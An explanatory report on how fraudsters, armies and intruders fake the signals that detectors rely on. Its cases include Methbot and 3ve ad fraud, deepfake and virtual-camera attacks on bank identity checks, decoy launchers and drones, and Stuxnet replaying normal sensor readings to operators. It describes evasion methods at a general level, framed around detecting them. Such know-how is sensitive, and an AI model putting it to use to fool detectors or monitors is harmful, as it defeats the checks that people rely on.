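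Those figures show better targeting, but they alone do not show that on-site inspectors caught more offenders. With 40 percent fewer visits, the success rate has to rise by two thirds to find the same number of problems. If 15 percent of visits used to find a problem, a rise of 10 points would exactly make up for the lost visits. If 30 percent did, the same rise would leave inspectors finding a fifth fewer problems than before. The ministry's figures also cover violations of every kind, not only false data. A plant that looks clean in both satellite data and its own falsified readings may now wait longer for an inspector to arrive with a portable sampler.

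## How do fraudsters imitate the signals that fraud detection checks?

Fraud detection relies on indirect signals because no instrument can measure a customer's honesty the way a portable sampler measures the dust in a factory's exhaust. A bank, a shop or an advertising company can check what kind of device is connecting, whether its network address belongs to a home or a data centre, how the mouse moves, and sometimes whether a live face matches the photograph on a passport. Most honest customers produce the right signals without knowing that anyone checks them.

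A signal used to detect fraud is most reliable while nobody has a reason to fake it. Once money depends on the signal, fraudsters can profit by imitating it, and they already have the access they need because they control the phone or computer that sends it. AI companies face the same problem when customers open disguised accounts to copy their models.

### An audience of rented servers

Web advertisers pay for people to see their ads but cannot watch those people. They rely on the data a visitor's browser sends about the page, the machine and the visitor's actions, and whoever controls the machine can make it send almost anything.

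Aleksandr Zhukov, a Russian working from Bulgaria and Russia, ran an advertising fraud scheme between September 2014 and December 2016 that became known as Methbot. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*, other advertising networks paid his company to place video advertisements on websites. He rented more than 2,000 servers in commercial data centres, mostly to load those advertisements on blank pages. The servers falsely identified the pages as belonging to more than 6,000 real publishers, including the New York Times.

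Each server also had to look like a person browsing at home. Its software reported a screen and mouse that did not exist, and identified itself as an ordinary browser on a personal computer. It scrolled, stopped videos midway, appeared to be signed in to Facebook, and clicked a random number of times. The number was presumably random because thousands of visitors all clicking exactly three times would have looked unnatural.

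Zhukov also had to disguise the visitors' network addresses, because the databases that the advertising industry uses to look up who holds an address would have shown that the visitors were in data centres. He leased more than 765,000 addresses, registered them in the names of major American internet providers, and entered false locations and uses. This falsified both the signal and the reference data for checking it, so a detector that looked up an address got a wrong answer from a source the industry trusted.

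The internet providers could have served as an independent check on this lie, since they knew which addresses were theirs. It is unclear whether anyone asked them, because the Justice Department does not explain what exposed the scheme. The scheme lasted a little over two years. Companies paid more than $7 million for advertisements that no human saw, and Zhukov kept more than $4.8 million of it. A jury convicted him in May 2021 of wire fraud, money laundering and conspiracy to commit both, and a judge in Brooklyn sentenced him that November to ten years in prison.

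### From false addresses to real ones

3ve, which grew larger than Methbot, began as a small network in 2016, while Methbot was still running. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Is This the "3ve" of the Digital Ad Fraud Age?* (2018) summarizes the charges. The operators infected personal computers with malware, about 1.7 million of them at the peak. They still generated traffic in data centres, but sent it through the infected computers so it reached advertisers from real home IP addresses.

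That removed Methbot's weak point. Anyone who looked up one of these addresses would find a household, and the internet provider would confirm that the household was its customer. The database was accurate, but the detector could no longer assume that a home address meant someone at home was looking at the page.

Better detection of data-centre traffic could explain the change. Crowell & Moring write that fraudsters quickly find ways around blacklists, but they give no evidence that better detection caused this change. The two operations also overlapped in 2016, so 3ve's operators were not simply reacting to Methbot's end. They were certainly trying to avoid detection, however, because their software did not run on computers where it found security programs.

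Google and White Ops, a cybersecurity firm, began tracking 3ve in early 2017 and shared their findings with the FBI by March. The FBI took the network down in late 2018, after Malaysian authorities arrested one of the suspects. To do so, the FBI redirected the traffic and executed warrants covering 23 internet domains and 89 servers. The fraud continued for about a year and a half after its discovery because investigators needed time to find the people and the servers, and early blocking would have shown the operators which part of their disguise had failed. For a similar reason, Global Fishing Watch did not disclose the pattern that identified the false warship tracks.

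Prosecutors alleged that the two schemes together took more than $35 million, most of it presumably through 3ve. No one knows how much advertising fraud went undetected. Crowell & Moring cite expert estimates for 2017 that range from $6.5 billion to $65 billion, out of $209 billion spent on digital advertising.

### False faces in front of the camera and behind it

Many banks and crypto exchanges let people open accounts from home. The applicant photographs an identity document and then takes a selfie or a short video, and software compares the two faces. A liveness check tests whether the camera is recording a living person rather than a picture of one.

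A fraudster can hold something false up to the camera, such as a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. Engineers call this a presentation attack, and it works like the cold pack on the freezer's probe. In an injection attack, the fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds the app a false video as if the camera had just recorded it.

*Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) explains that a detector built to catch presentation attacks can miss injection attacks. Liveness checks look for blinking, facial movement and depth, which a printed photograph lacks. In a live face swap, a real person sits in front of a real camera while software replaces the face in every frame and passes the result to the app. When the person blinks or turns as asked, the false face does too. The video also has no paper texture or screen glare, because the camera filmed a real person.

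On 11 August 2026, Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* (2026) reported that Spain's National Police had arrested a man in Murcia after the AI "mask" he was wearing on video failed. He was trying to obtain electronic signature certificates that would have let him sign documents in other people's names. OECD's *AI Deepfake Used for Identity Fraud Uncovered After System Malfunction in Murcia* (2026), an AI incident database entry, reports 38 attempts using more than 30 identities. The newsletter This Week in Fintech adds that his real face showed when the video lagged for a fraction of a second during a live identification session. He had also allegedly built a lighting rig to imitate the security features of genuine identity documents.

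So a fault in the suspect's equipment exposed him. The reports do not establish how many of the 38 attempts succeeded, how long he had been making them, or whether the person conducting the session noticed the face or someone found it later in a recording. The reports also describe an arrest, and no court has yet tested their claims.

In a Dutch case that has reached a verdict, a man used doctored images of his own face to get past the identity check at the bank ABN AMRO, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). He got some of the identity documents he used from social media and others from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam and sent copies of their papers. The fraud came to light when one application combined a woman's identity document with a man's face.

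The defendant said that he knew nothing of any deepfakes and that someone else had taken over his computer remotely and generated the images, but the court did not accept this. Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026) reports that he opened 47 accounts and that the court sentenced him in June 2026 to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026) reports that he opened accounts for months and that criminals posing as bank staff used some of them to defraud people. It is unclear whether he used injection or another method to get edited pictures into an app that asks for a fresh selfie. He was careless in matching faces to documents, and a more careful fraudster might have lasted longer.

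ChongLuaDao's *Cybercrime gangs are bypassing bank security using unauthorized tools on Telegram* (2026), on a Vietnamese anti-scam site, retells a case from an investigation that MIT Technology Review published in April 2026. A worker at a money-laundering centre in Cambodia opened a banking app and chose a photograph of a man as the profile picture. When the app asked for a live face, he showed it a still picture of a woman who had nothing to do with the account. The app let him in after he spent about 90 seconds fitting her face into the frame. It should have refused the picture both because it wasn't live and because it didn't show the account holder. This was a single login, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

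The magazine's reporters also examined 22 public Telegram channels and groups, in Chinese, Vietnamese and English, that offered stolen biometric data and software for getting past face checks. Biometric Update's *KYC bypass tools sold on Telegram to defeat biometric checks* notes that the sellers promised access to well-known institutions, including the crypto exchange Binance and the Spanish bank BBVA. These promises are advertising, so they are good evidence that customers exist but much weaker evidence that the products work.

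### How capable the tools are

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026), an assessment that does not come from sellers, collected 17 face-swapping tools and eight injection tools discussed on dark-web forums, Telegram and other social media between July 2024 and April 2025.

Five of the 17 face-swapping tools could work in real time, and only three of those could send the result into a live identity check. Six reproduced fine facial movements well. Two handled poor lighting better than the others, but mainly in still or recorded material. About 11 were meant for entertainment and other creative uses.

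The researchers based these counts entirely on the face-swapping tools' own websites and documentation, and did not test the tools. Developers may exaggerate what a product can do or not mention a criminal use.

The Forum reports that three of the injection tools were free and the others cost between about $10 and $3,000. Most lost synchronization when a check required actions in an unpredictable order, and only one had even partial success. The tools sometimes got past checks that ran in a web browser, but generally failed against modern verification software inside an app that could detect whether someone had tampered with it. The Forum gives no success rates, did not test every tool against every commercial product, and warns that its sample may not be representative.

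Its summary nevertheless says that some of the tools can undermine digital identity checks, which product documentation cannot establish. But the collection closed in April 2025, and face-swapping software has since had more than a year and a half to improve. The arrest in Murcia suggests that at least one person thought live face-swapping worked well enough to attempt it 38 times.

Most figures for the growth of these attacks come from companies that sell protection against them. The Forum cites iProov, which observed 783 percent more injection attacks in 2024, and Jumio, which noted an 88 percent rise in 2025. Without the starting number, a 783 percent increase could be a rise from 10 attacks to 88 or from 10,000 to about 88,000. Vendors can also only count the attacks they detect, so their totals can rise when their products improve or they gain customers, even if fraudsters make no more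 attempts. The same caution applies to Sumsub, another seller of identity checks, which found that the share of identity fraud combining several tactics rose from 10 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2025.

### Testing the camera instead of the picture

Even if a fake picture is perfect, a detector can check where it came from. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues, who work at Verigram, an Almaty company with a likely commercial interest in the subject, do this with software that ignores the image. The software tries to change the camera's picture height and frame rate, sometimes to values that no ordinary camera offers, and records what the camera reports, what it delivers and how long the change takes.

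A physical camera usually needs time to reconfigure its hardware. A virtual camera, a program that the computer treats as a camera, tends to change settings almost at once and may report a change that never happened. In one pair of sessions, four of the six changes took more than 50 times as long on the real camera as the slowest change on the virtual one. Devices and browsers vary too much for any single measurement to be conclusive, so the team trained a statistical model on all the measurements together.

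The data covered 32,812 sessions, of which 30,000 were genuine and 2,812 used a virtual camera. The team kept a fifth of them for the final test. The model has to draw a line somewhere, and a stricter line catches more virtual cameras but also rejects more real ones:

| Virtual cameras missed | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues call the most lenient setting balanced, with good usability, but it rejects one honest user in seven. The figures for the strictest setting are also less reliable than they look. A fifth of the 2,812 attacks is about 560, and 0.1 percent of 560 is roughly half an attack. That row of the table therefore depends on the one or two virtual cameras that were hardest to recognize, and another sample could give quite a different number. The team says that training on more data noticeably improved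 the results, but does not give the new figures.

A detector's miss rate applies to each attempt, so a fraudster who keeps trying is more likely to succeed at least once. Someone who made 38 attempts against a detector that missed 10 percent of them could expect about four to get through. If the detector missed 1 percent and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would still be about one in three. A service can lower these odds by recognizing when repeated applications come from the same equipment, even if the names and faces change.

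The detector does not have to stop everything, because fraud is a business with costs. An attempt is worth making as long as

chance of passing × value of an account > cost of an attempt

Suppose an account is worth $200 to a criminal and each attempt costs $5. The fraud breaks even if 2.5 percent of attempts succeed, so it is very profitable against a detector that misses 10 percent of them and loses money against one that misses 1 percent. But in this study, the 1 percent setting also rejects two thirds of genuine users, which few banks would accept.

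The team proposes running the test at a lenient setting and using other checks to catch what it misses. Applicants who fail the test could also go to a human examiner instead of being turned away, although most of them would be honest, since nearly all applicants are. The study did not cover ways of inserting video without a virtual camera.

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues concede that an attacker could falsify the camera's answers too, but judge that this would take more effort than it is worth. That may hold while few services use the test. If hundreds of banks adopted it, passing it would be worth more, and one programmer could do the work once and sell the result to thousands of fraudsters. Such a market already exists in the Telegram channels. Faking the answers would then be worth the effort, and fraud detection services would have to find something new to measure.

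The Forum expects the same pattern with liveness checks, forecasting more injection attacks as more services ask applicants to move on command. Fraudsters will keep holding up photographs for now, presumably because it is cheap and some apps, like the one in Cambodia, still accept them.

### Prompts that nobody can prepare for

A check can require the applicant to turn left, smile and look up in a random order. It can also flash light from the screen and test whether the shading on the face changes to match. A live face swap can respond where a prerecorded video cannot, because a real person is following the instructions, but the software needs time to process each frame and often gets the light wrong.

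The World Economic Forum therefore recommends recording how long the face takes to react, as well as whether it reacts. It found that most injection tools lost synchronization under such prompts, which supports this, but without success rates it is unclear how much protection the prompts add. A tight time limit would reject some honest applicants who hesitate or have slow connections. Faster computers will also shorten the delay that reveals a face swap. In Murcia, the man's face swap was apparently convincing in live sessions until the video stuttered.

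### What the account does afterwards

A fraudster has to fake a face for only a minute or so to open an account, but then has to use the account, usually to receive stolen money and pass it on. DNB, the Dutch central bank, says that banks must keep monitoring customers once they are "through the gate" and report unusual transactions to the country's Financial Intelligence Unit. The bank keeps the payment records itself, so the fraudster cannot edit them as he can edit a selfie.

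A fraudster can spread activity out so that each observer sees little of it. This Week in Fintech describes a case from Sift, a fraud-detection company, in which someone used one email address to make $4 payments with 94 stolen cards to find out which still worked. The payments went to five food and delivery businesses, and the full pattern emerged only from their pooled data.

A company that sells such pooling chose this successful example, and it gives no detection rate. In the ABN AMRO case, by contrast, the accounts were being used for fraud, but according to prosecutors the mismatched face, not the movement of money, prompted the bank's investigation.

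Fraudsters can also fake behaviour, as Methbot did with mouse movements. A criminal might leave a new account idle for months, or use it for small everyday payments, before using it for fraud. But this delays the income from every account and gives the person whose name is on the account more time to discover it.

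## How well do physical decoys work against modern sensors?

Fraudsters usually own the phone or computer that sends the data, but an army trying to mislead an enemy drone has no access to the drone's sensors, so it changes the scene in front of them. A decoy needs to copy only the features that the enemy's sensor measures: shape and shadow for a camera, warmth in the right places for a heat sensor, and echo strength for a radar. The sensor records those features accurately, and someone later wrongly concludes that the object is a tank.

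Russia's Iskander-M, a short-range ballistic missile, releases decoys that copy only some features of a missile. Gluck (2022), in *Russia Deploys Missile Decoys in Ukraine*, summarizes a New York Times report, based on US intelligence officials, that the decoys emit radio signals to confuse radars and heat to attract interceptors. They hardly need to look like missiles, because the radars and interceptors don't work by sight.

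### Counting tanks in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over its treatment of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. Serbian air defences kept most of the aircraft above 10,000 feet. Haun (2019), in *Attacking Fielded Forces*, recalls searching for tanks from an A-10 attack aircraft by eye and with binoculars, while the Serbian army hid its armour and put out more and more decoys. When the war ended, NATO troops entered Kosovo and could look at what the bombs had hit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) sets out four competing counts of the vehicles and guns struck:

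| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Serbian army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The Defense Department's figures are rounded. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force* puts the 10 June tally at 122 tanks, or 41 percent of the total. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, reduced the number to 110 after officials saw Serbian forces withdrawing with their armour, then ordered the review that produced the figure of 93.

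The review examined 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. According to The Independent's *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*, investigators found 26 wrecks and validated another 67 strikes from other evidence. They attributed 19 reports to double counting and nine to decoys, and could not confirm the remaining 60. A British minister's answer to Parliament in Hansard (2000) divides the 26 wrecks into 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns. Newsweek's figure of 14 therefore probably counts the same wrecks without the guns, and the dispute is over the 67 strikes validated without a wreck.

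NATO's explanation was that armies clear damaged vehicles from the battlefield. The Serbs had until 20 June to leave and, according to True Blue, had about a hundred heavy transporters, while the survey team of 35 started work only in July. Newsweek relied on a leaked document that it described as a suppressed report, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* identifies it as a working draft, based on data from July, by the part of the team that examined mobile targets. Dejevsky (2000), in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed*, reported the document's total as 58 accurate strikes, against 744 that NATO had "confirmed". But a survey of the wrecks left in July gives a minimum count of the vehicles hit, because it cannot include any damaged tanks that the Serbs towed home.

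NATO's count has a different weakness, because reviewers could validate a strike with just the aircrew's report and one other source, which could be the cockpit video. If the pilot mistook a plywood tank for a real one, a video filmed from the same height would confirm that the bomb hit it but would be weak evidence that the tank was real. Nearly half of the validated strikes had three or more sources, which helps if some of them came from closer observation or a different kind of sensor.

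Everyone who published a count had a stake in the number. The Serbian general who admitted to losing 13 tanks also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO planes. Rebecca Grant, who wrote True Blue, had consulted for the US Air Force on its analysis of the campaign, and she points out that air and land forces use strike counts as evidence in a long-running argument. Yugoslavia's annual arms-control declarations don't settle the matter, because they show a fall of only nine main battle tanks between the start of 1999 and the start of 2000, fewer than the 14 destroyed tanks that NATO found on the ground.

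The number of strikes that hit decoys is even less certain. NATO identified nine, or 5 percent of the 181 reports. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes also hit decoys, the share would be 38 percent, and it would be higher if some of the 67 validated strikes did too. Across all types of target, True Blue gives 25 decoys against 1,102 validated strikes. These figures don't support the popular story that most of NATO's bombs hit decoys, though they can't rule out a large effect.

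Haun argues that bombing a few decoys was sensible anyway. Pilots at medium altitude could rarely tell a decoy from a tank, so they struck whatever they found, and if the target vanished when hit, it had probably been a decoy. Targets were scarce and bombs were plentiful. In general, a strike is worth making when

chance that the target is real × value of destroying it > cost of the weapon

Suppose that destroying a rocket launcher is worth as much as five missiles. If there are three decoys for every real launcher and the attacker can't tell them apart, a missile has a one in four chance of hitting a real one. A strike is then worth one and a quarter missiles on average, slightly more than the one missile it uses. With five decoys for every launcher, the chance falls to one in six, and a strike is worth less than the missile it uses. Decoys therefore work better against an attacker with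 a few expensive missiles than against one with a large stock of cheap bombs.

### Wooden launchers and foam drones in Ukraine

In the summer of 2022 Ukraine put out wooden copies of HIMARS, the American truck-mounted rocket launcher. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles* relays a Washington Post report that the copies could be indistinguishable from the real launcher through a drone's camera. According to the report, the drones sent the positions to Russian ships in the Black Sea, which fired Kalibr cruise missiles at the decoys.

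A senior Ukrainian official, speaking anonymously, said that wooden copies of HIMARS launchers had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles in a few weeks. Task & Purpose notes that the Washington Post cited both Ukrainian and American officials and obtained photographs, so the copies certainly existed, but the missile count comes from one official whose side benefits from the story. An American diplomat, quoted by Army Recognition, said that Russia claimed to have disabled more HIMARS than Ukraine had received. Russian crews may have been counting wooden launchers as real ones, or Russia may have been exaggerating.

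The retired American general Ben Hodges told Michigan Public (2022) that Russia was firing "multimillion dollar cruise missiles" at Ukraine's decoy launchers. The price of a decoy is less clear, though Task & Purpose calls them cheaply made. If a missile cost $2 million and a decoy $20,000, each missile fired at a decoy would cost Russia as much as a hundred decoys cost Ukraine, even without counting any real launchers saved. Ukrainian officials revealed the deception themselves, and as far as is known, Russian analysts had not exposed it. The disclosure warned Russia to look more closely but also gave it reason to doubt its sightings of real launchers.

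Russia has used decoys to overload Ukraine's air defences. Associated Press' *Investigation reveals a Russian factory's plan to mix decoys* describes Operation False Target, in which Russia sends cheap foam drones without warheads alongside armed ones. According to a person familiar with Russian production and a Ukrainian electronics expert, by November 2024 unarmed drones made up more than half of the drones attacking Ukraine and as much as 75 percent of new drones leaving a factory in Tatarstan. UATV's *AP* adds that Russia developed the plan in late 2022 and that some decoys carried rags or foam instead of explosives.

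These drones imitate much more of the real weapon than a wooden launcher does, because they fly and return a radar echo. AP found that neither radar nor electronics experts could tell which ones were armed. If half the incoming drones are unarmed and the defenders fire one interceptor at every drone, they use two interceptors for each armed one. If three quarters are unarmed, they use four. Holding fire would save interceptors but could let a warhead through. Ukraine can at least check its estimates afterwards, because the wreckage falls on its own territory, whereas Russia cannot inspect the remains of a launcher behind Ukrainian lines.

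### Iran's launchers

The United States and Israel have had a similar problem in Iran, where they have bombed missile launchers without troops on the ground to count the wrecks. On 27 March, a month into the war, Stewart, Ali and colleagues (2026) reported for Reuters that the United States could be certain of having destroyed only about a third of Iran's missiles. Bombing had probably damaged, destroyed or buried another third. The article cites five people familiar with US intelligence.

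Estimates of Iran's surviving launchers differed widely. The Soufan Center's *Iran’s Missile and Drone Arsenal Remains Potent* (6 April 2026) reports an American estimate of roughly half and an Israeli estimate of 20 to 25 percent, and suggests that the two countries used different criteria. By May, American agencies estimated that Iran had kept about 70 percent of its mobile launchers, according to The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal*.

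Iran's use of decoys is one reason US intelligence could not be sure how many launchers had been destroyed, according to the New York Times reporting summarized in *Iran said restoring bombed missile bunkers within hours after being struck*. Militarnyi's *US Intelligence*, drawing on the same reporting, also cites equipment hidden in deep caves. Iranian crews were digging out bombed bunkers within hours, so a real launcher that analysts had counted as destroyed could return to service. The Soufan Center says only that some of the destroyed launchers are believed to have been decoys, and their share remains unknown.

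The Pentagon preferred to count the missiles Iran fired, a measure that decoys cannot distort because they fire nothing. On 19 March the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that ballistic missile attacks on American forces were down 90 percent. But US officials also assessed that Iran was deliberately firing less to save its missiles, in which case the drop overstates the damage. Haun similarly argues that in Kosovo, a low count of destroyed tanks may mean that the bombing failed or that it frightened the enemy into keeping its tanks hidden.

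Iran has its own reasons to exaggerate. *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reviewed American footage of US strikes in July and concluded that they had hit empty crates, abandoned boats and decoys because the United States had run out of targets.

A dispute over a helicopter shows how little such videos can prove. On 4 March the Israeli military posted infrared footage of a strike that it said hit an Iranian Mi-17. NDTV reports that some viewers thought the helicopter was painted on the ground, because its blades looked the same after the explosion, while others thought the movement of the smoke pointed to a real target. SEE Check's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* found no official confirmation that the helicopter was a decoy, and found that a picture shared as proof of other painted aircraft was made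 with AI. According to Dawn, the analyst Tal Hagin identified a fake satellite image on the same theme. People can now fake evidence that a decoy worked.

The United States uses decoys in Iran too. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) calls wreckage found there the clearest evidence yet that American forces are using the ADM-160, a small flying decoy launched from aircraft. Most claims in this war have weaker evidence behind them. The wreckage proves that a decoy was there, but not that an Iranian radar crew mistook it for an aircraft.

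### Why several kinds of sensor help

An aircraft painted on concrete may fool a camera directly overhead, but it looks flat from the side, warms and cools with the concrete, and has no fuselage to reflect radar. A wooden launcher has the right shape from every side, but it needs metal to return a convincing radar echo and a heater to look recently driven on a thermal camera. When the attacker adds a new kind of sensor, the defender has to add a feature to every decoy, while the attacker can use the same sensor on thousands of objects. Similarly, an inspector shown dummy servers learns more from measuring their power use than from counting them.

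Haun's mission on 8 April 1999 shows how one sensor can correct another. An airborne radar detected a convoy of 50 vehicles, but when Haun flew over it he saw refugees. The radar had detected the movement correctly but could not distinguish tractors from tanks. Video from a Predator drone then showed two armoured carriers and a tank. Haun saw three armoured vehicles himself and fired an infrared-guided missile at the largest, which he identified as a self-propelled gun. When he returned in 2010, two brothers from the village confirmed what he had hit.

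A month later he bombed a barn. A drone had seen armour moving into a similar building the day before, intelligence reports placed tanks in the village, and muddy tracks led from military earthworks to the barn door. The signs were genuine, but the Serbs had left the previous day, and the barn held a car, a tractor and 60 sheep. The clues agreed because they all came from the tanks' earlier presence, but none showed what was in the barn when he bombed it. Extra sources help less when they could all be wrong for the same reason.

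Relying on more sensors also has drawbacks. If each of three sensors recognizes a real launcher 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will recognize only 73 percent of real launchers. An attacker who waits for all three to agree wastes fewer missiles on decoys but misses more than a quarter of the real launchers. The best sensor may also be unavailable. In Kosovo, commanders often diverted Predator drones from searching for tanks to watching refugees.

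### Tyres and target recognition

Automatic target recognition, software that picks out targets in sensor data, must handle both decoys and real targets disguised as something else. In August 2023 satellite images showed car tyres laid across the wings and fuselages of Russian bombers at Engels air base. TWZ's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested that the tyres break up the aircraft's infrared outline, which some missiles compare with a stored image. Russia had recovered a fairly intact Storm Shadow, a cruise missile whose seeker works this way, and could have studied what the seeker looks for. Oleniak reports in *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires* that Russia also painted aircraft on its airfields and covered the paintings with tyres, presumably to make them resemble the disguised bombers.

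Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave the same explanation in 2024. The Defense Post quotes her as saying that "a lot of computer vision models" have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. TWZ's headline was that the US military "confirms" the purpose of the tyres, but that word is too strong for an American official's account of Russian intentions. Her remark also does not include trial results, such as the models' error rates with and without tyres, or establish that any missile missed a bomber because of them.

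Developers can retrain a model on pictures of tyre-covered aircraft, but Xataka On points out that the other side can then cover its aircraft with something else. Laying out tyres takes a ground crew and a truck, while retraining requires new images, testing and an update to every weapon that uses the model. A seeker that also measured the aircraft's height or radar echo would be harder to defeat this way, because tyres do little to hide the size of a bomber.

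## What have intruders done to the readings and logs that defenders watch?

An intruder who has broken into a computer network can change correct sensor readings on their way to the people and programs that depend on them, without having to deceive the sensors themselves, as an army must when it puts out wooden launchers. In the best-documented case, a malicious program called Stuxnet did this at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, in Iran.

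### How Stuxnet hid rising pressure

Enrichment plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges. The rotors turn so fast that even a moderate rise in gas pressure strains them. Iran used an old design, the IR-1, that broke often. Iran built centrifuges faster than they broke and relied on an automatic protection system to keep the plant running. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the rest of its cascade, a group of 164 connected by pipes. If the loss of several centrifuges raised the pressure, an exhaust valve opened to let gas out. Industrial controllers, small computers that read sensors and operate machinery, ran this system.

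Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, reconstructs from the program's code two attacks on the rotors. The earlier version took over the controllers of the protection system and placed itself between the sensors and the plant's own software. It usually passed the readings through unchanged. When it detected certain conditions in the plant, it recorded the sensor readings for 21 seconds and fed that recording to the plant's software in a loop. Meanwhile it closed valves at both ends of the cascade, so gas kept flowing in but could not get out.

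The operators' screens showed the 21-second recording of normal operation. The software that should have raised an alarm or relieved the pressure used the same recording, so it detected no problem, and its commands no longer reached the valves anyway. One false recording defeated both the human and the automatic supervision at Natanz because both relied on the same source of data.

The attackers needed a second falsification to keep the exhaust valves closed. A small separate controller at each stage of the cascade read the pressure there and opened the valve when the pressure rose too high, so the replayed data would not have affected it. Langner thinks, but is not certain, that Stuxnet changed the calibration of these devices so that they interpreted any pressure as normal. The sensors would then have responded correctly to the gas, but the readings would have been wrong. A gauge with its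 own dial and no data link to the controllers would have shown the true pressure.

Stuxnet itself kept monitoring the real condition of the centrifuges, probably through their vibration sensors. It ended each attack before hundreds of them failed at once, which would have led Iranian engineers to the cause. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by the American security company Symantec, describes the same replay of normal values in this early version and reports that the code also blocked changes to the valves. A suspicious operator might therefore have been unable to reopen them from the control room.

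The two analyses are strong evidence of what the program could do, because other specialists can examine the same code. Neither team could observe the program running at Natanz, so their analyses are weaker evidence of what happened there.

Real pressure readings fluctuate slightly, and an hour of replaying a 21-second loop would repeat the same fluctuations about 171 times. A program that looked for exact repetition could have detected the loop, although an attacker who understands a plant's physics well enough can calculate false readings without such repetition.

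### Frozen speeds

In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler method. The new version left the pressure alone and raised the speed of the centrifuge rotors from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed the rotors to 120 revolutions per minute and brought them back up, which took 50 minutes in all. A rotor vibrates as it passes through certain speeds, and each time it may break.

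This version of Stuxnet suspended the controller's normal software during the attack. That software had been copying the current rotor speeds into the controller's memory, where any monitoring screen would read them, so when it stopped, the last values stayed there. Since the rotors normally run at a constant speed, an unchanging number would have looked right. Langner notes that almost every publication on Stuxnet wrongly describes this version as replaying recorded data. It is unclear whether anyone at Natanz had a screen that showed rotor speeds at all.

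This time Stuxnet left the protection system working, so that system would have shut off broken centrifuges as usual. Operators could have seen that centrifuges were failing, but not why, and failures were routine at the plant.

### What exposed it, and what it achieved

Langner points out that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard 164 machines slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. The sound would have been an independent check that no software could alter, but as far as is known, nobody acted on it.

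VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, discovered Stuxnet in 2010 and alerted the rest of the industry. The false readings had not exposed it. The version the company found, from 2009, could copy itself between Windows computers using stolen digital certificates and several software flaws that were not yet publicly known, and it eventually reached about 100,000 computers. Someone had submitted a sample of the quieter early version to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, but no antivirus company understood it. Symantec thinks that version may have begun operating as early as November 2005. The campaign therefore went unrecognized for at least two years and perhaps for almost five.

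In *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, an earlier Symantec analysis, Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) say Stuxnet was meant to reprogram industrial controllers and hide the changes from the equipment's operator. Langner considers American agencies likely suspects and notes that senior officials were eager to tell a New York Times reporter about the operation.

Stuxnet's physical effect is much harder to establish. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* finds that a major problem directly affected at least 11 cascades of 164 centrifuges each, or about 1,800 in total, between November 2009 and late January 2010. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visited the plant, put normal breakage at up to ten percent a year, or about 45 of those 1,800 in three months. A loss of close to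 1,000 would far exceed that.

The timing fits Stuxnet, but Langner warns that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers it infected and that the trouble could have had another cause. He says Stuxnet did not destroy a substantial share of the centrifuges or greatly reduce Iran's output of enriched uranium, though he estimates that it set the nuclear programme back two years. In the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in stock.

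Langner believes the attackers wanted modest damage, so that rotors would wear out early and Iranian engineers would lose confidence in their plant. The attackers took care to avoid a catastrophe in the first version, which supports his view. But an attack designed to look like ordinary breakage leaves much the same record as one that failed, and Symantec interprets the change of method as a sign that the first version did not fully achieve its goals.

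### Loss of view and false view

Engineers call it a loss of view when an operator's screen goes blank or a link to a pumping station drops. The operators know they are missing information and can send someone to look, run the equipment by hand or shut it down. In a false view, the screen shows plausible but wrong values, so the operators have no reason to do any of these things. Jamming and spoofing a ship's GPS differ in the same way. MITRE's ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack methods whose changes are recorded in *Updates* (2026), lists blocked reports and falsified reports from industrial equipment as separate techniques.

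Stuxnet's second version shows how easily a loss of view can become a false view. The controller had stopped updating the speeds, but nothing marked the old values as old. If each value had included the time it was measured, a screen could have shown that the displayed speed was up to 50 minutes out of date.

Loss of view can force a plant to stop production while staff find out what is happening. Staff may also not investigate it where links often fail for innocent reasons. But it at least gives operators a chance to limit the damage.

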